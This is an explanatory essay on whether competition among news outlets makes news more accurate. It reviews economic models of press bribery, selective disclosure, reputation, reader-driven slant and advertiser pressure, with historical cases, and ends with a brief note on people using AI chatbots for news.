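# Does competition among news outlets make news more accurate, and what follows for AI?

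## What competition and accuracy mean in a market for news

One of the standard arguments for a free press is that when many newspapers, broadcasters and websites compete to cover the same events, errors and lies do not last, because some rival gains by exposing them. American law relies heavily on this idea. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) cites counts showing that it appears in 126 Supreme Court opinions and in 87 policy documents of the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that regulates broadcasting.

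It is not obvious that competition makes news more accurate. Rival outlets check one another, but they also compete to please readers, and a paper that tells its readers they were right may outsell one that corrects them. *Another view of news bias as selling point* compares news to cars, which have come to need repair less often under competitive pressure. If bias is a flaw in the product, competition should make it rarer too. But in an interview there, the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan said that competition and talk of bias had both grown over the same twenty years. His remark proves little by itself, because rivals who expose each other's bias also produce more talk of it.

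### The marketplace of ideas

The argument goes back to *Areopagitica*, a 1644 pamphlet in which the English poet John Milton attacked the licensing of books. He asked who had ever known Truth to lose to Falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He also suspected that booksellers with monopolies had helped to obtain the licensing order, and he warned that magistrates would be misinformed sooner if the liberty of printing fell into "the power of a few".

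Two centuries later, the philosopher John Stuart Mill explained the mechanism behind this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. They can make up for this by correcting their errors through discussion and experience, provided that someone presents them with the contrary facts and arguments. Mill saw that this often fails to happen. Most people trust the opinion of "the world", but by that they mean the part of it they meet, such as their own party, sect, church or class.

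Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the contest between ideas to a market in 1919, when he dissented in *Abrams v. United States*. The Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of a group of Russian immigrants for leaflets that called for a general strike against American intervention in Russia. In his opinion, reprinted by Teaching American History, Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". The phrase "marketplace of ideas" came later, from Justice William O. Douglas, according to FEE, an American free-market foundation. *The competition of ideas* (2001), a paper in political philosophy, describes how defenders of the comparison argue that if good ideas drive out bad ones unaided, a state that censors some and promotes others can only get in the way. Holmes wrote that he was speaking only of opinions and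 exhortations. A report of how many people died in a battle is neither, so his famous sentence about the market does not strictly cover news.

Gentzkow and Shapiro set out a more exact version from statistical theory. A rational listener who hears many pieces of evidence will come to believe the true statement and reject the false one if the evidence bears on the question and the pieces are statistically independent. Independence means that an error in one piece does not make an error in another more likely.

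Multiple reports are much stronger evidence when outlets reach them independently. If a claim is as likely true as false and each outlet gets it right six times in ten, one report raises the odds on what it asserts to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Among 100 independent outlets, about 60 will be right and 40 wrong, and the surplus of 20 raises the odds on the truth to 1.5 to the power of 20, more than 3,000 to 1. If all 100 outlets reprint one wire story, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate findings will feel nearly certain and will be wrong four times in ten. Variety therefore matters as much as number. Outlets that are similar in place, culture or politics tend to draw on similar information and make the same mistakes, so each adds less.

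### Three meanings of competition

Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude from this that the statistical argument does not require more than one firm, which weakens the usual case for competition. A monopolist could sample every source and print a fair summary, which is roughly what reporters and editors do. An economic case for competition has to rest on whether rivals give an outlet an incentive to collect, check and publish information that it otherwise wouldn't.

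"Competition" can mean several things. For Milton and Mill, it means more points of view, that is, more accounts that rest on different evidence or argue for different conclusions. Media regulators usually mean more independent owners. Economists who study other industries mean stronger rivalry for money, which in news includes rivalry for attention, because outlets sell attention to advertisers.

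More owners do not necessarily bring more points of view. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reports that original reporting made up less than a third of the content of French online news media in 2013. An outlet is independent, for the purposes of accuracy, if it has its own owner and its own sources, so another title that reprints the same material does not count. Gentzkow and Shapiro made a rough count by asking mayors' offices in 40 American cities how many independent outlets came to their press conferences. The smallest cities typically had four or five regulars, and the larger ones had around ten. Those numbers are old. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from an estimated $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022, according to Capozza and colleagues' review, and a newspaper with less money sends fewer people to press conferences.

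Two outlets compete for money when a price cut by one draws customers away from the other. News outlets have two sets of customers, readers and advertisers. Capozza and colleagues note that from 1956 to 2012, American newspapers took in roughly two to five times as much from advertisers as from readers. In 2020, readers paid more than advertisers for the first time in the series. Online, an outlet funded by advertising earns money from each click, so outlets compete for attention with every headline.

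Gentzkow and Shapiro contrast this with competition in what they call the information market. Two outlets compete there if they cover the same events and at least some people learn what both of them report. The *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* barely compete for readers, yet a story in one can reach the other's readers through television, the web or conversation. An outlet's size matters little in this market. When it seemed the *New York Times* might not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, a senior figure there threatened to print them in the *Vineyard Gazette*, a tiny paper he owned. Bigger outlets would almost certainly have picked up the story, but the market-share measures that competition authorities use would give the *Gazette* almost no weight.

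One event can affect these kinds of competition differently. A new website that rewrites other outlets' stories adds an owner and increases competition for clicks, but it adds no new evidence. If two outlets merge and keep both newsrooms, there is one fewer owner, but the number of points of view may stay the same.

### Accurate reports and accurate beliefs

Accuracy means closeness to the facts, and it can describe either a report or the belief a reader forms from it.

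*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares news accounts of a battle American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News began by reporting that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fending off simultaneous ambushes. Al Jazeera's English website began with the military's vow to continue aggressive tactics. It also reported that commanders admitted having no proof of the 54 deaths, and that the only bodies at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. The *New York Times* wrote "as many as 54" where Fox had "at least 54". All of these statements could be true at once. Slant is a systematic lean of this kind, and an outlet can produce it through false statements, omission, selection or wording.

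Gentzkow and colleagues sort the techniques into two groups. Distortion covers false statements and needless omissions, as when an outlet withholds a scandal it could have printed. If Fox had reported that the hospital held no civilian bodies, either Fox or Al Jazeera would have been wrong. Filtering covers selection and summary, which no outlet can avoid, since no report can hold every fact. Anyone scoring accuracy can compare a distorted report with a truthful version, but a filtered report generally has no such version, so a critic can say only that one outlet leans further left or right than another. Gentzkow and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence on which group is more common, though they thought filtering plays a large part in practice.

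*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) uses an invented example to show how slant affects readers. Unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One paper, under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new level without the old one and quotes a gloomy economist. Another, under "Turnaround in Sight", gives the rise of 0.2 points without either level and quotes a cheerful stock-market strategist. Neither prints anything false. A single-source reader, who follows only one outlet, comes away fearful or hopeful but without the full figures. A cross-reader, who compares several outlets, can combine the level from one paper with the rise from the other to recover the original figures.

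Competition could therefore leave every report as slanted as before and still help a cross-reader learn more. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, asks whether competition makes individual outlets more accurate, so that even someone who reads only one is better informed, or merely lets the whole truth come out for a hypothetical reader who samples many. The second benefit matters little if few people read that way.

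A reader's beliefs can also be more or less accurate than the reports they read. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that if a newspaper always adds the same amount to a figure and a reader knows this, the reader can subtract it and form an accurate belief from an inaccurate report. A reader who rejects an accurate report, on the other hand, keeps any false belief it would have corrected. Researchers therefore have to measure the accuracy of reports and beliefs separately. They can measure the accuracy of reports by checking articles against the record. *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?* (Angelucci and Prat, 2024) measured beliefs through eleven monthly surveys with 15,000 participants in the United States, which showed people a true political news story and a fake one and recorded which they chose and how confidently.

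### Where slant comes from

Supply-driven bias is slant that comes from owners, journalists, advertisers or governments. In 1970, after two years of critical coverage in the *Washington Post*, President Nixon ordered the White House staff not to meet with anyone from the paper or return its calls, and to keep giving its competitors special treatment. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote the memo containing this order as an example of the ways a government can influence the press even where the constitution protects it.

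Demand-driven bias is slant that an outlet supplies because its audience rewards it. One source of this demand is belief confirmation, a preference for reports that agree with what one already thinks. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine readers who believe that corporate executives are crooks and would rather read about their indictments than their accomplishments. Demand for slant can also arise among people who care only about accuracy. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, someone who is sure that Elvis Presley is dead will reasonably think less of a tabloid that reports him alive. By the same reasoning, someone who is sure of something false will mistrust an outlet that reports the truth.

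Supply-driven and demand-driven bias can look identical from outside. A conservative paper in a conservative town may reflect its owner's politics or its readers'. Competition should affect the two differently, and formal models of news markets divide on this point. Because readers can leave for a rival, competition gives an owner a reason to stop slanting news against their wishes, but a reason to keep slanting it if they like the slant. Researchers still dispute which kind of bias dominates. Shleifer thought in 2015 that research on American newspapers had settled the matter quite conclusively in favour of reader demand, but in 2026 Capozza and colleagues called it an open question.

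### News as an experience good

Even readers who want accurate news have trouble identifying it before they buy. Economists use the term "experience good" for a product whose quality a buyer can judge only by consuming it, and Gentzkow and Shapiro regard information as the purest case. A front-page headline or television teaser reveals a little, but people have to read or watch to learn the rest. They therefore buy news based on the quality they expect, which they judge by the outlet's reputation.

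Readers may be unable to judge a news report's accuracy even after reading it. People know whether a restaurant meal was good once they have eaten it, but someone who has read an article on the effects of a tax cut may know only whether it was clear and enjoyable, not whether it was right. To judge that, the reader needs feedback, meaning later evidence of whether the report was accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues observe that feedback comes quickly for sports results, the weather and elections, but much less readily for the effect of government stimulus spending on economic growth. A rival outlet's report can substitute for feedback, but only if the rival did its own reporting and readers come across it. According to Capozza and colleagues, the effect of more competition on bias therefore depends on whether readers value accuracy and whether they can verify it.

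AI assistants, the chatbots and AI search tools that answer users' questions, raise the problem again. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent of respondents worldwide in a year, and that a third of those users ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Companies compete to supply these answers, but a person who asks only one assistant is a single-source reader who also relies on that assistant to do the checking.

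## Theory: when rivals expose falsehood

Economists have built several formal models in which adding an outlet makes news more accurate. In most of them, someone such as a government, an owner or an advertiser wants to keep facts from readers, and a rival outlet makes this harder. The models give different reasons for the rival's interference, so they fail under different conditions.

### When a government pays for silence

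*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that tries to bribe the press. A politician in power has done something bad, and every outlet has proof. The politician offers to pay each outlet to stay quiet, and the outlets decide separately whether to accept. If even one publishes, every voter finds out, and the outlets that publish split the revenue from the story.

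Gentzkow and Shapiro give a simplified version. Let N be the number of outlets, R the total revenue from the story and V the value of suppression to the government. To suppress the story, the government has to pay every outlet at least R, because an outlet that refuses when all the others have accepted has the story to itself and earns the whole of R. Paying each outlet only its lost share of the revenue, R/N, is therefore not enough. The payments come to at least NR in total, which the government can afford only if V/N ≥ R.

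Suppose V is $12 million and R is $3 million. Silencing four outlets costs $12 million, which the government can just afford. A fifth outlet raises the cost to $15 million, which is too much, so the story comes out. Bribing only some of the five is useless, because one outlet's report is enough to inform everyone. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare the government's task to holding a cartel together, which gets harder with each additional member who could profit by breaking the agreement.

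Besley and Prat's full model also accounts for how hard it is to get money to an outlet. If bribery laws force the government to spend $2 to deliver $1 of benefit, each outlet in the example costs $6 million to silence, and the government can afford only two. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to pay and private companies with many shareholders the hardest. An owner with other businesses can receive the bribe through them. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a government could reward it by limiting Asian car imports or building roads.

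How hard it is for the government to silence the press depends on how many outlets hold the evidence. In one extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on watching the government, and only those that spend enough get proof. The government can ignore the rest. In the example, if only four of fifty outlets have the story, they are as easy to silence as if there were only four outlets in total.

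Some evidence fits the model. Besley and Prat cite the records of Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief who bribed much of Peru's establishment under President Alberto Fujimori. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers held more than 75 per cent of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Causation could also run the other way, since a leader who has ruled for a decade has had time to concentrate the press among a few allies. Besley and Prat call the comparison crude and draw no causal conclusion from it.

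The Pentagon Papers illustrate the mechanism. The *New York Times* began printing the documents in 1971, and the Nixon administration obtained a court order to stop it. While the *Times* was publishing, the *Washington Post* could only rewrite its rival's stories and credit them. Once the order stopped the *Times*, the *Post* could get an exclusive. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, offered them to the *Post*, which printed them. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, later said the episode had graduated the paper into the highest ranks. When a Supreme Court justice asked whether the government still wanted to block material that had already appeared, its lawyer said this would be "futile".

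But before he went to the *Post*, Ellsberg had offered the papers to the three national television networks, which all refused. Gentzkow and Shapiro presume that they feared legal action, which points to a weakness in the model. A government has to pay every outlet it bribes, but if it can credibly threaten ruin and everyone obeys, it could in principle silence five hundred outlets as cheaply as five. Broadcasters are especially exposed because they need licences. After the *Post*'s first Watergate stories, Nixon told two aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" and pointed out that it had a television station with a licence to renew. More than thirty Florida stations came up for renewal in the next cycle, and only the two that the *Post* owned faced challenges, though no direct evidence ties Nixon to those challenges.

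More outlets can still help against threats, because some have less to lose than others. If each outlet has a one-in-ten chance of finding the story worth the punishment, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent with five outlets and 88 per cent with twenty. This calculation assumes that the outlets' circumstances differ independently, which is less plausible when the threat is prison, because that frightens every editor.

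Competition can also lead an outlet to publish a story it had agreed to hold. In April 2004 CBS News had photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff telephoned the anchor, Dan Rather, and asked him to hold them back, partly for the safety of American hostages. CBS agreed. It then learned that the reporter Seymour Hersh had some of the pictures and that the *New Yorker* was about to publish them, and it broadcast the photographs on 28 April. No detailed record of CBS's deliberations is available, but Rather told viewers that other journalists were about to publish their own versions.

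### When sources have opposite interests

Outlets may have their own reasons for hiding facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between biased sources brings out the truth if they can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. They found that competition may be unnecessary. Suppose auditors grade a senator's accounts from 1, the worst, to 5, and a newspaper that supports the senator has the report. A sceptical reader takes silence to mean a 1. The newspaper will therefore publish any grade of 2 or more, and the reader learns the grade either way.

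This only works if the reader knows that the paper has the report and which side the paper is on. If the paper might not have seen the report, its silence is only weak evidence of a bad grade, so it can hide one. A second newspaper that opposes the senator solves the problem, because it will gladly print a 1. Gentzkow and Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's condition in general terms: whatever the facts are, some source must want them known. A reader who sees every source then learns the truth without interpreting anyone's silence. Republican and Democratic papers came close to this arrangement during the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s.

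Two newspapers on the same side don't meet the condition, and neither do two newspapers backing opposed parties if both parties took money from the same company. Readers must also hear both sides. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare people who each follow one partisan outlet to a jury in which half the members hear only the prosecution and the other half hear only the defence.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when publishing evidence is expensive, a reader can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even if the two are opposed. In their model, each source has its own evidence and the reader hears from all of them. Suppose a source has mildly favourable evidence that it must pay lawyers to clear. If it stays silent, the reader will think worse of its cause than the evidence warrants, and a lone source might pay to correct that. When there is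 a second source, on either side, the first can expect the other's evidence to move the reader towards the truth anyway. It then has less reason to pay the lawyers, so each source discloses less.

The effect reverses when concealment, rather than disclosure, costs money. In January 2015, American road-safety regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A source that risks such a fine hides only evidence bad enough to be worth the risk, and its silence leaves the reader thinking too well of its cause. A second source tends to correct this impression, so the first gains less from concealment and discloses more. A newspaper risks legal bills and angry officials if it prints a story, and embarrassment if readers discover that it withheld one. Whether a rival makes it more forthcoming depends on whether printing or withholding would hurt it more.

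Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, drop the assumption that sources cannot lie. In their model, bigger lies do more harm to the source, for instance through lawsuits or lost reputation. In one of their numerical examples, a reader should support a policy only if its true effect is above zero. A lone source that favours the policy reports every effect between −0.1 and 0.1 as 0.1, so the reader wrongly supports the policy when its true effect is between −0.1 and zero.

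An opposing source can challenge these inflated reports, but it also lies. Sanesi and Vaccari show that adding this source helps the reader if its penalty for lying is large enough. As the penalty rises, the mistakes the source causes disappear, but it still checks the first source. They conclude that a variety of sources and penalties for lying complement each other. Their result depends partly on how trusting the reader is initially. A sufficiently sceptical reader can get almost the whole truth from the first source alone, and may do worse with both.

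### When outlets want a reputation for accuracy

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) assume that readers want only the truth and outlets want only to be thought accurate. Outlets in their model still slant the news, because readers think less of an outlet that contradicts their beliefs, as in the Elvis Presley example.

Suppose readers think it 80 per cent likely that a bridge is safe. Half of all outlets are good and always right, and the other half are poor and right 60 per cent of the time. A good outlet has an 80 per cent chance of reporting that the bridge is safe. A poor outlet has a 56 per cent chance, made up of a 48 per cent chance that the bridge is safe and the outlet gets it right, and an 8 per cent chance that the bridge is unsafe and the outlet gets it wrong. If an outlet reports that the bridge is safe, the chance that it is a good outlet rises from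 50 to 59 per cent, or 80/(80 + 56). If it reports danger, the chance falls to 31 per cent, or 20/(20 + 44).

A poor outlet whose reporter finds cracks in the bridge therefore has a reason to call it safe. In the model, such outlets suppress findings that contradict readers' prior belief more often when that belief is stronger. This can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets, because readers would value honest reports more.

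A paper has more reason to report honestly if readers may later learn the truth. If inspectors later close the bridge, a paper that warned of danger is 62.5 per cent likely to be good, or 1/(1 + 0.6), and a paper that called it safe is certainly poor. But a paper must decide what to print before it knows whether readers will ever find out. Suppose its editors had no view of the bridge beforehand, and the reporter's findings leave them 60 per cent sure that it is unsafe. If readers always learn the truth, an honest warning gives the paper an expected standing of 37.5 per cent (0.6 × 62.5), against 25 per cent (0.4 × 62.5) for suppressing it. If readers never learn the truth, the warning gives 31 per cent and suppression 59 per cent. If the paper's income is proportional to its standing, an honest warning earns at least as much as suppression when readers learn the truth at least 69 per cent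 of the time.

Rival outlets can provide this feedback. If each rival has an independent one-in-five chance of reaching a given reader with the correct account, five rivals together reach 67 per cent of readers, which in this example is slightly too few to make the paper print the warning. Six reach 74 per cent, which is enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove more generally that slant falls as the number of rivals grows and disappears when there are enough of them.

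These theories assume that the rivals know the truth and have reputations of their own to protect. Extra papers with the same owner do not help if readers judge the owner by all of them. If two sister papers contradicted each other, readers would know that the owner got something wrong, so the second paper repeats whatever the first one printed. A rival that mainly wants to damage a competitor will work to expose real errors if readers can check its evidence, but it may invent errors if they can't.

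The result also weakens when readers disagree and each follows only one outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that one outlet can then slant left for left-leaning readers while the other slants right. It is also possible for both to report honestly, and the model does not determine which outcome will occur. If readers get enough feedback from other sources, only the honest outcomes remain possible.

If feedback restrains slant, reports should be most accurate where readers soon learn the facts. Weather forecasts fit this prediction. When forecasters put the chance of rain or snow at 20 per cent, it falls about 20 per cent of the time. But people plan their days around the weather, so they may insist on accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at American football, where fans might enjoy hearing that their team will win. They compared the predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from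 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. Of the two New York teams, the editors picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often, and they showed no overall favouritism towards the local teams. The test covers only one newspaper and two teams, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that papers flatter readers whenever readers would like it.

Outlets act as though reputation matters once someone exposes a false report. In 2004 CBS broadcast a report on President George W. Bush's service in the National Guard that relied on fraudulent documents. It later dismissed or asked for the resignations of the segment's producer and two senior executives. We can't infer from such scandals how many false reports were never exposed.

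### When a rival shows what an outlet missed

A newspaper can also leave its readers ignorant by not looking for news. Newspapers once used horse relays and carrier pigeons to get stories first, and some shot down their competitors' birds. The direct reward for a scoop seems too small to explain such effort, because nobody can copyright a fact and other outlets repeat it within hours. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that outlets are competing for reputation.

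In the model, strong outlets uncover every story. A weak outlet can do the same only if it pays for reporting. Readers don't know which kind they are reading. Suppose a weak outlet has a monopoly and readers expect it to pay. When it prints nothing, they conclude that nothing happened, just as they would if a strong outlet printed nothing. Their opinion of the outlet therefore never changes, whatever it prints. The outlet can stop paying without losing reputation, so it does.

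If the weak outlet faces a rival that always finds the story, readers will notice when the weak outlet misses it. Suppose a story breaks on one day in four, and being caught without it would cost the weak outlet $100,000 in future revenue. The outlet will then pay up to $25,000 a day for the reporting needed to keep up. Readers can also catch errors by comparing reports. A monopolist's mistakes and omissions do it little damage because readers never see the material behind its report, but a convincing contradiction from a competitor gives them much more to judge it by.

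The rival provides this benchmark only if it does its own reporting. To isolate the effect of comparison, Gentzkow and Shapiro also assume that the rival takes no customers, as with the *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times*, which serve different cities. A rival in the same city also takes revenue that would have paid for reporters, and Gentzkow and Shapiro consider the combined effect ambiguous.

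### When owners or advertisers want slant

If readers dislike slant, competition for customers can itself reduce it. Gentzkow and colleagues model an owner who will give up some profit to influence readers. A monopolist slants the news, though not so far that people stop reading. If there are two owners, each can win every reader by slanting slightly less than the other, so both keep reducing their slant until none is left. This happens even if the owners have the same politics, but only if readers know how slanted each outlet is before they choose one.

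*What Do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2006) applies similar reasoning to advertisers. American newspapers depended mainly on advertising at the time, and some news makes readers less receptive to ads. A carmaker, for example, has reason to dislike thorough coverage of global warming.

Their worked example measures accuracy from 0, for no coverage of a sensitive topic, to 1, for full coverage. A monopoly newspaper chooses 1 while advertising is a small part of its business. As advertising becomes more important, the paper cuts accuracy to 0.43 and eventually to 0.38, the lowest level its more demanding readers will accept. When there are two papers, one initially offers less accurate news to readers who care less about accuracy. But at the level of advertising that led the monopolist to cut accuracy, both papers move to full accuracy and charge readers nothing. Each reader now brings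 in so much advertising money that neither paper is willing to lose any readers, and once the price is zero, they attract readers through accuracy.

Advertisers can undo this by threatening to leave. In the 1990s Chrysler wrote to a hundred newspapers and magazines in which it advertised, requiring them to alert it in advance to any content readers might find "provocative or offensive". NBC lost its contracts with Coca-Cola in 1970 after airing a documentary critical of the company's treatment of workers in Florida, and then stopped making documentaries on controversial domestic issues that involved an important advertiser. When Ellman and Germano let advertisers commit to such threats, accuracy at both papers falls to 0.38, as low as under monopoly. Accuracy also falls sharply if papers can set a price below zero, for example by including valuable coupons, because they then use advertisers'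 money to pay readers to accept worse news.

### What all these models need

Each of these models assumes that some people want to know the truth. In the bribery example, a story worth $3 million to each of five outlets was too expensive to suppress. If the audience would rather not hear the story, and it is worth only $100,000 to each outlet, the same $12 million can silence 120 outlets. An outlet that ignores an awkward fact also loses no standing with readers who are glad to have missed it. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed for its own sake, therefore leads to different conclusions about competition.

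The outlets must also have independent sources. If five newspapers rely on one news agency, a government can keep a story out of all five by silencing the agency.

Finally, readers have to come across the contradictions. Besley and Prat assume that a story in one outlet reaches every voter, which is roughly what happened with the Pentagon Papers. If a story instead reaches only the readers of the paper that prints it, a government can leave hostile papers alone and pay only those whose readers might still change their votes.

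## Theory: when rivalry rewards slant or thins out reporting

If readers enjoy news that agrees with them, competition gives newspapers a reason to supply it. Mullainathan and Shleifer modeled such a market. Competition can also worsen the news for readers who want only the facts, because checking a story takes money and time, and competition leaves an outlet with less of both.

### One reader and one newspaper

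Put the state of the economy on a scale on which 0 is neutral and higher numbers are better. A newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s and prints d + s. A reader believes that the true figure is b. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the paper is worth this much to the reader:

u − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here u is the value of having news at all and P is the paper's price. The weight χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, which takes effort to see through. The weight φ (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes a report far from b. Squaring makes a gap of 4 four times as unpleasant as a gap of 2.

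The slant that suits this reader best is:

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

The newspaper starts from the data and moves its report part of the way towards the reader's belief. Suppose the data are 0, the reader believes 4, and the weights on disagreement and slant are both 1. An honest report of 0 reduces the reader's utility by 16 through disagreement. A report of 4 removes the disagreement but reduces utility by 16 through slant. A report of 2 reduces it by 4 for each, or 8 in total, which is the smallest possible reduction. If φ, the weight on disagreement, is zero, the reader wants only facts, and newspapers print the data unaltered whether or not they have a competitor.

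### When readers agree with one another

Now suppose every reader believes 4. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that this happens with news about a foreign country that most people distrust, or about the prosecution of an unpopular group. A monopolist prints 2 and charges as much as readers will pay. If a second newspaper enters, it also prints 2, and the two undercut each other until the price reaches zero (the model ignores printing costs).

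An honest paper could not break into this market. Its report would leave readers worse off by 16 instead of 8, and it could not make up the difference by charging less, because the slanted papers are already free. Competition has made the news cheaper but left the reports as inaccurate as before. The result is the same for any number of papers.

Papers mix the data with their readers' beliefs, so a politician who decides which data reach the press first can influence what every paper prints. In one of Mullainathan and Shleifer's examples, a politician announces the discovery of a Chinese spy at Los Alamos, the American nuclear laboratory. The announcement turns the discussion towards Chinese espionage and away from incompetence at the Department of Energy. If the first stories also shape readers' beliefs, later papers will slant towards the same account, even if they have no political leaning.

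### When readers disagree

Readers' beliefs diverge on other subjects, such as a president's record. Suppose they are spread evenly from −4 to 4, the data are 0, both weights are 1 and news is worth 70 to everyone. A monopolist prints 0, the middle of the range. Disagreement lowers the value of the news by 16 for readers at either end, so the monopolist can charge at most 54 without losing them.

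Two rivals behave very differently. Mullainathan and Shleifer let each paper choose a position and slant towards it by the formula above. In equilibrium, when neither paper can gain by moving, each position is one and a half times as far from the centre as the most extreme readers. The two papers cater to imaginary readers at −6 and 6, and print −3 and 3 respectively.

| | One paper | Two rivals |
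|---|---|---|
| Reports when the data are 0 | 0 | −3 and 3 |
| Price of a paper | 54 | 48 |
| Net benefit to a reader at 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Net benefit to a reader at −4 or 4 | 0 | 12 |

Competition here helps the most extreme readers and hurts moderates, who pay 6 less but have to read a report that is 3 away from both the data and their own belief.

The papers go to these extremes to avoid a price war. If the left-hand paper moved its position from −6 to 0, it would attract 62.5 per cent of readers instead of 50. But the two papers would then be more alike, so readers would switch for a smaller discount, and the left-hand paper's price would fall from 48 to 30. For every 100 readers in the market, its income would drop from 2,400 to 1,875. A single owner of both papers would have no price war to avoid, so Mullainathan and Shleifer expect such an owner to offer two slants to suit different tastes,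 but not to go beyond the most extreme readers.

The exaggeration therefore depends on papers charging their readers. If both papers were free and funded by advertising, the left-hand paper would gain readers by moving inwards and lose nothing on price, so both would have reason to converge. That might drive away readers at the edges or leave room for a third outlet to serve them. The result also requires everyone to keep buying a paper. A reader at 0 loses 18 to slant and disagreement and pays 48, so that reader must value news at more than 66. If news is worth less, the papers stay closer together and can end up inside the range of readers' beliefs.

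A cross-reader who averages −3 and 3 gets the true figure only because the data are 0. If the data are 2, the papers print −2 and 4, which average 1. A monopolist would also print 1, because it too shades the news towards the middle of its readers' beliefs. The averaging reader is therefore no better off than under monopoly.

Mullainathan and Shleifer's own cross-reader instead combines the facts in both stories, as with the two unemployment reports. This recovers all the facts because papers in the model slant only by omission, and opposed papers omit different facts. In their example, the Monica Lewinsky scandal, left-wing outlets published whatever might excuse President Clinton, right-wing outlets published whatever might incriminate him, and a diligent reader of both could get a fairly complete picture. If all readers share a belief, both papers omit the same facts, so reading the second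 adds nothing.

Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude from this that differences among readers do more for accuracy than competition does. That holds for people who read several outlets, but those who read only one in a divided market get less accurate reports than a monopolist would have given them. They were therefore wary of proposals to bring more Western news to the Arab world. They expected it to attract people who already sympathised with the West, while Al Jazeera might respond by moving further from Western views. They based this prediction on their model and did not test it.

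### Agreement as a pleasure and agreement as evidence

Mullainathan and Shleifer support their assumption about readers with psychological research showing that people remember information better when it fits their beliefs and find it less credible when it does not. The credibility finding also fits the reputation model, in which readers mistrust a tabloid that reports Elvis Presley alive. Readers may want the truth and take agreement with what they already believe as a sign that a source is reliable.

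These two motives lead to the same choices on the day a report appears. In the cracked bridge example, suppose two readers believe the bridge is safe, and one enjoys agreement while the other takes it as evidence. Both choose the paper that calls the bridge safe. Their behaviour differs only after inspectors close it. The reader who took agreement as evidence now thinks better of the paper that printed a warning. The other has already enjoyed the reassurance and may go back to the paper that gave it for more on the next subject.

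The effect of competition depends on which kind of reader is more common. If readers value agreement only as a sign of quality, enough independent rivals eliminate slant, as in the reputation model, but if readers enjoy agreement for itself, a rival that prints an unwelcome truth loses them. The two explanations also predict slant on different subjects. If readers use agreement to judge quality, slant should be rare in election forecasts, because the vote count soon shows who was right. If they simply enjoy good news about their own party, flattering forecasts can keep selling election after election.

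Most readers probably have both motives, and the formula allows for both. If χ, the cost of slant, equals φ, the taste for agreement, a newspaper moves halfway from the data to its readers' belief. If χ is nine times φ, it moves only a tenth of the way. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results would be the same if the cost of slant came from damage to the outlet's reputation instead of from readers' dislike. They keep χ fixed when a second newspaper enters. If rivals expose one another's slant and so raise χ, competition can reduce slant even among readers who enjoy agreement, but it can't eliminate slant while φ is above zero.

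The two motives also differ in whom they harm. Readers who use agreement to judge quality end up with worse information than they wanted. Readers who enjoy agreement may be satisfied with slanted news, but it may also affect how they vote. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that political information can affect people other than the reader, so news that pleases its audience may still be bad for a democracy. Experimenters have tried to separate the two motives by varying how accurate or agreeable the available news is.

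### Dividing the revenue

Even if nobody wants slant, another newspaper may leave a town with less reporting. It costs the same to investigate a story for ten readers as for ten thousand. When a new paper takes some of the readers, each paper has less income to cover that cost.

Suppose readers and advertisers in a town spend $10 million a year on newspapers. Each paper needs $3 million for its offices, equipment and distribution, and spends whatever is left on reporters at $100,000 each. A single paper can employ 70 reporters. Two papers that split the revenue equally have $2 million each for reporters, enough for 20 each, or 40 in the town. Coverage falls by more than the number of reporters does, because both papers will send someone to the same council meetings and trials. If three papers split the revenue, each can employ only three reporters.

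The same problem arises with individual stories. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and brings in 80 cents for each existing reader. A paper with 100,000 readers would earn $80,000 from it, but if two papers had 50,000 readers each, either one would earn only $40,000 and lose money. A paper with a rival has a motive that a monopolist lacks, because the investigation might also win readers from the other paper. But, as with any scoop, that advantage may be short-lived.

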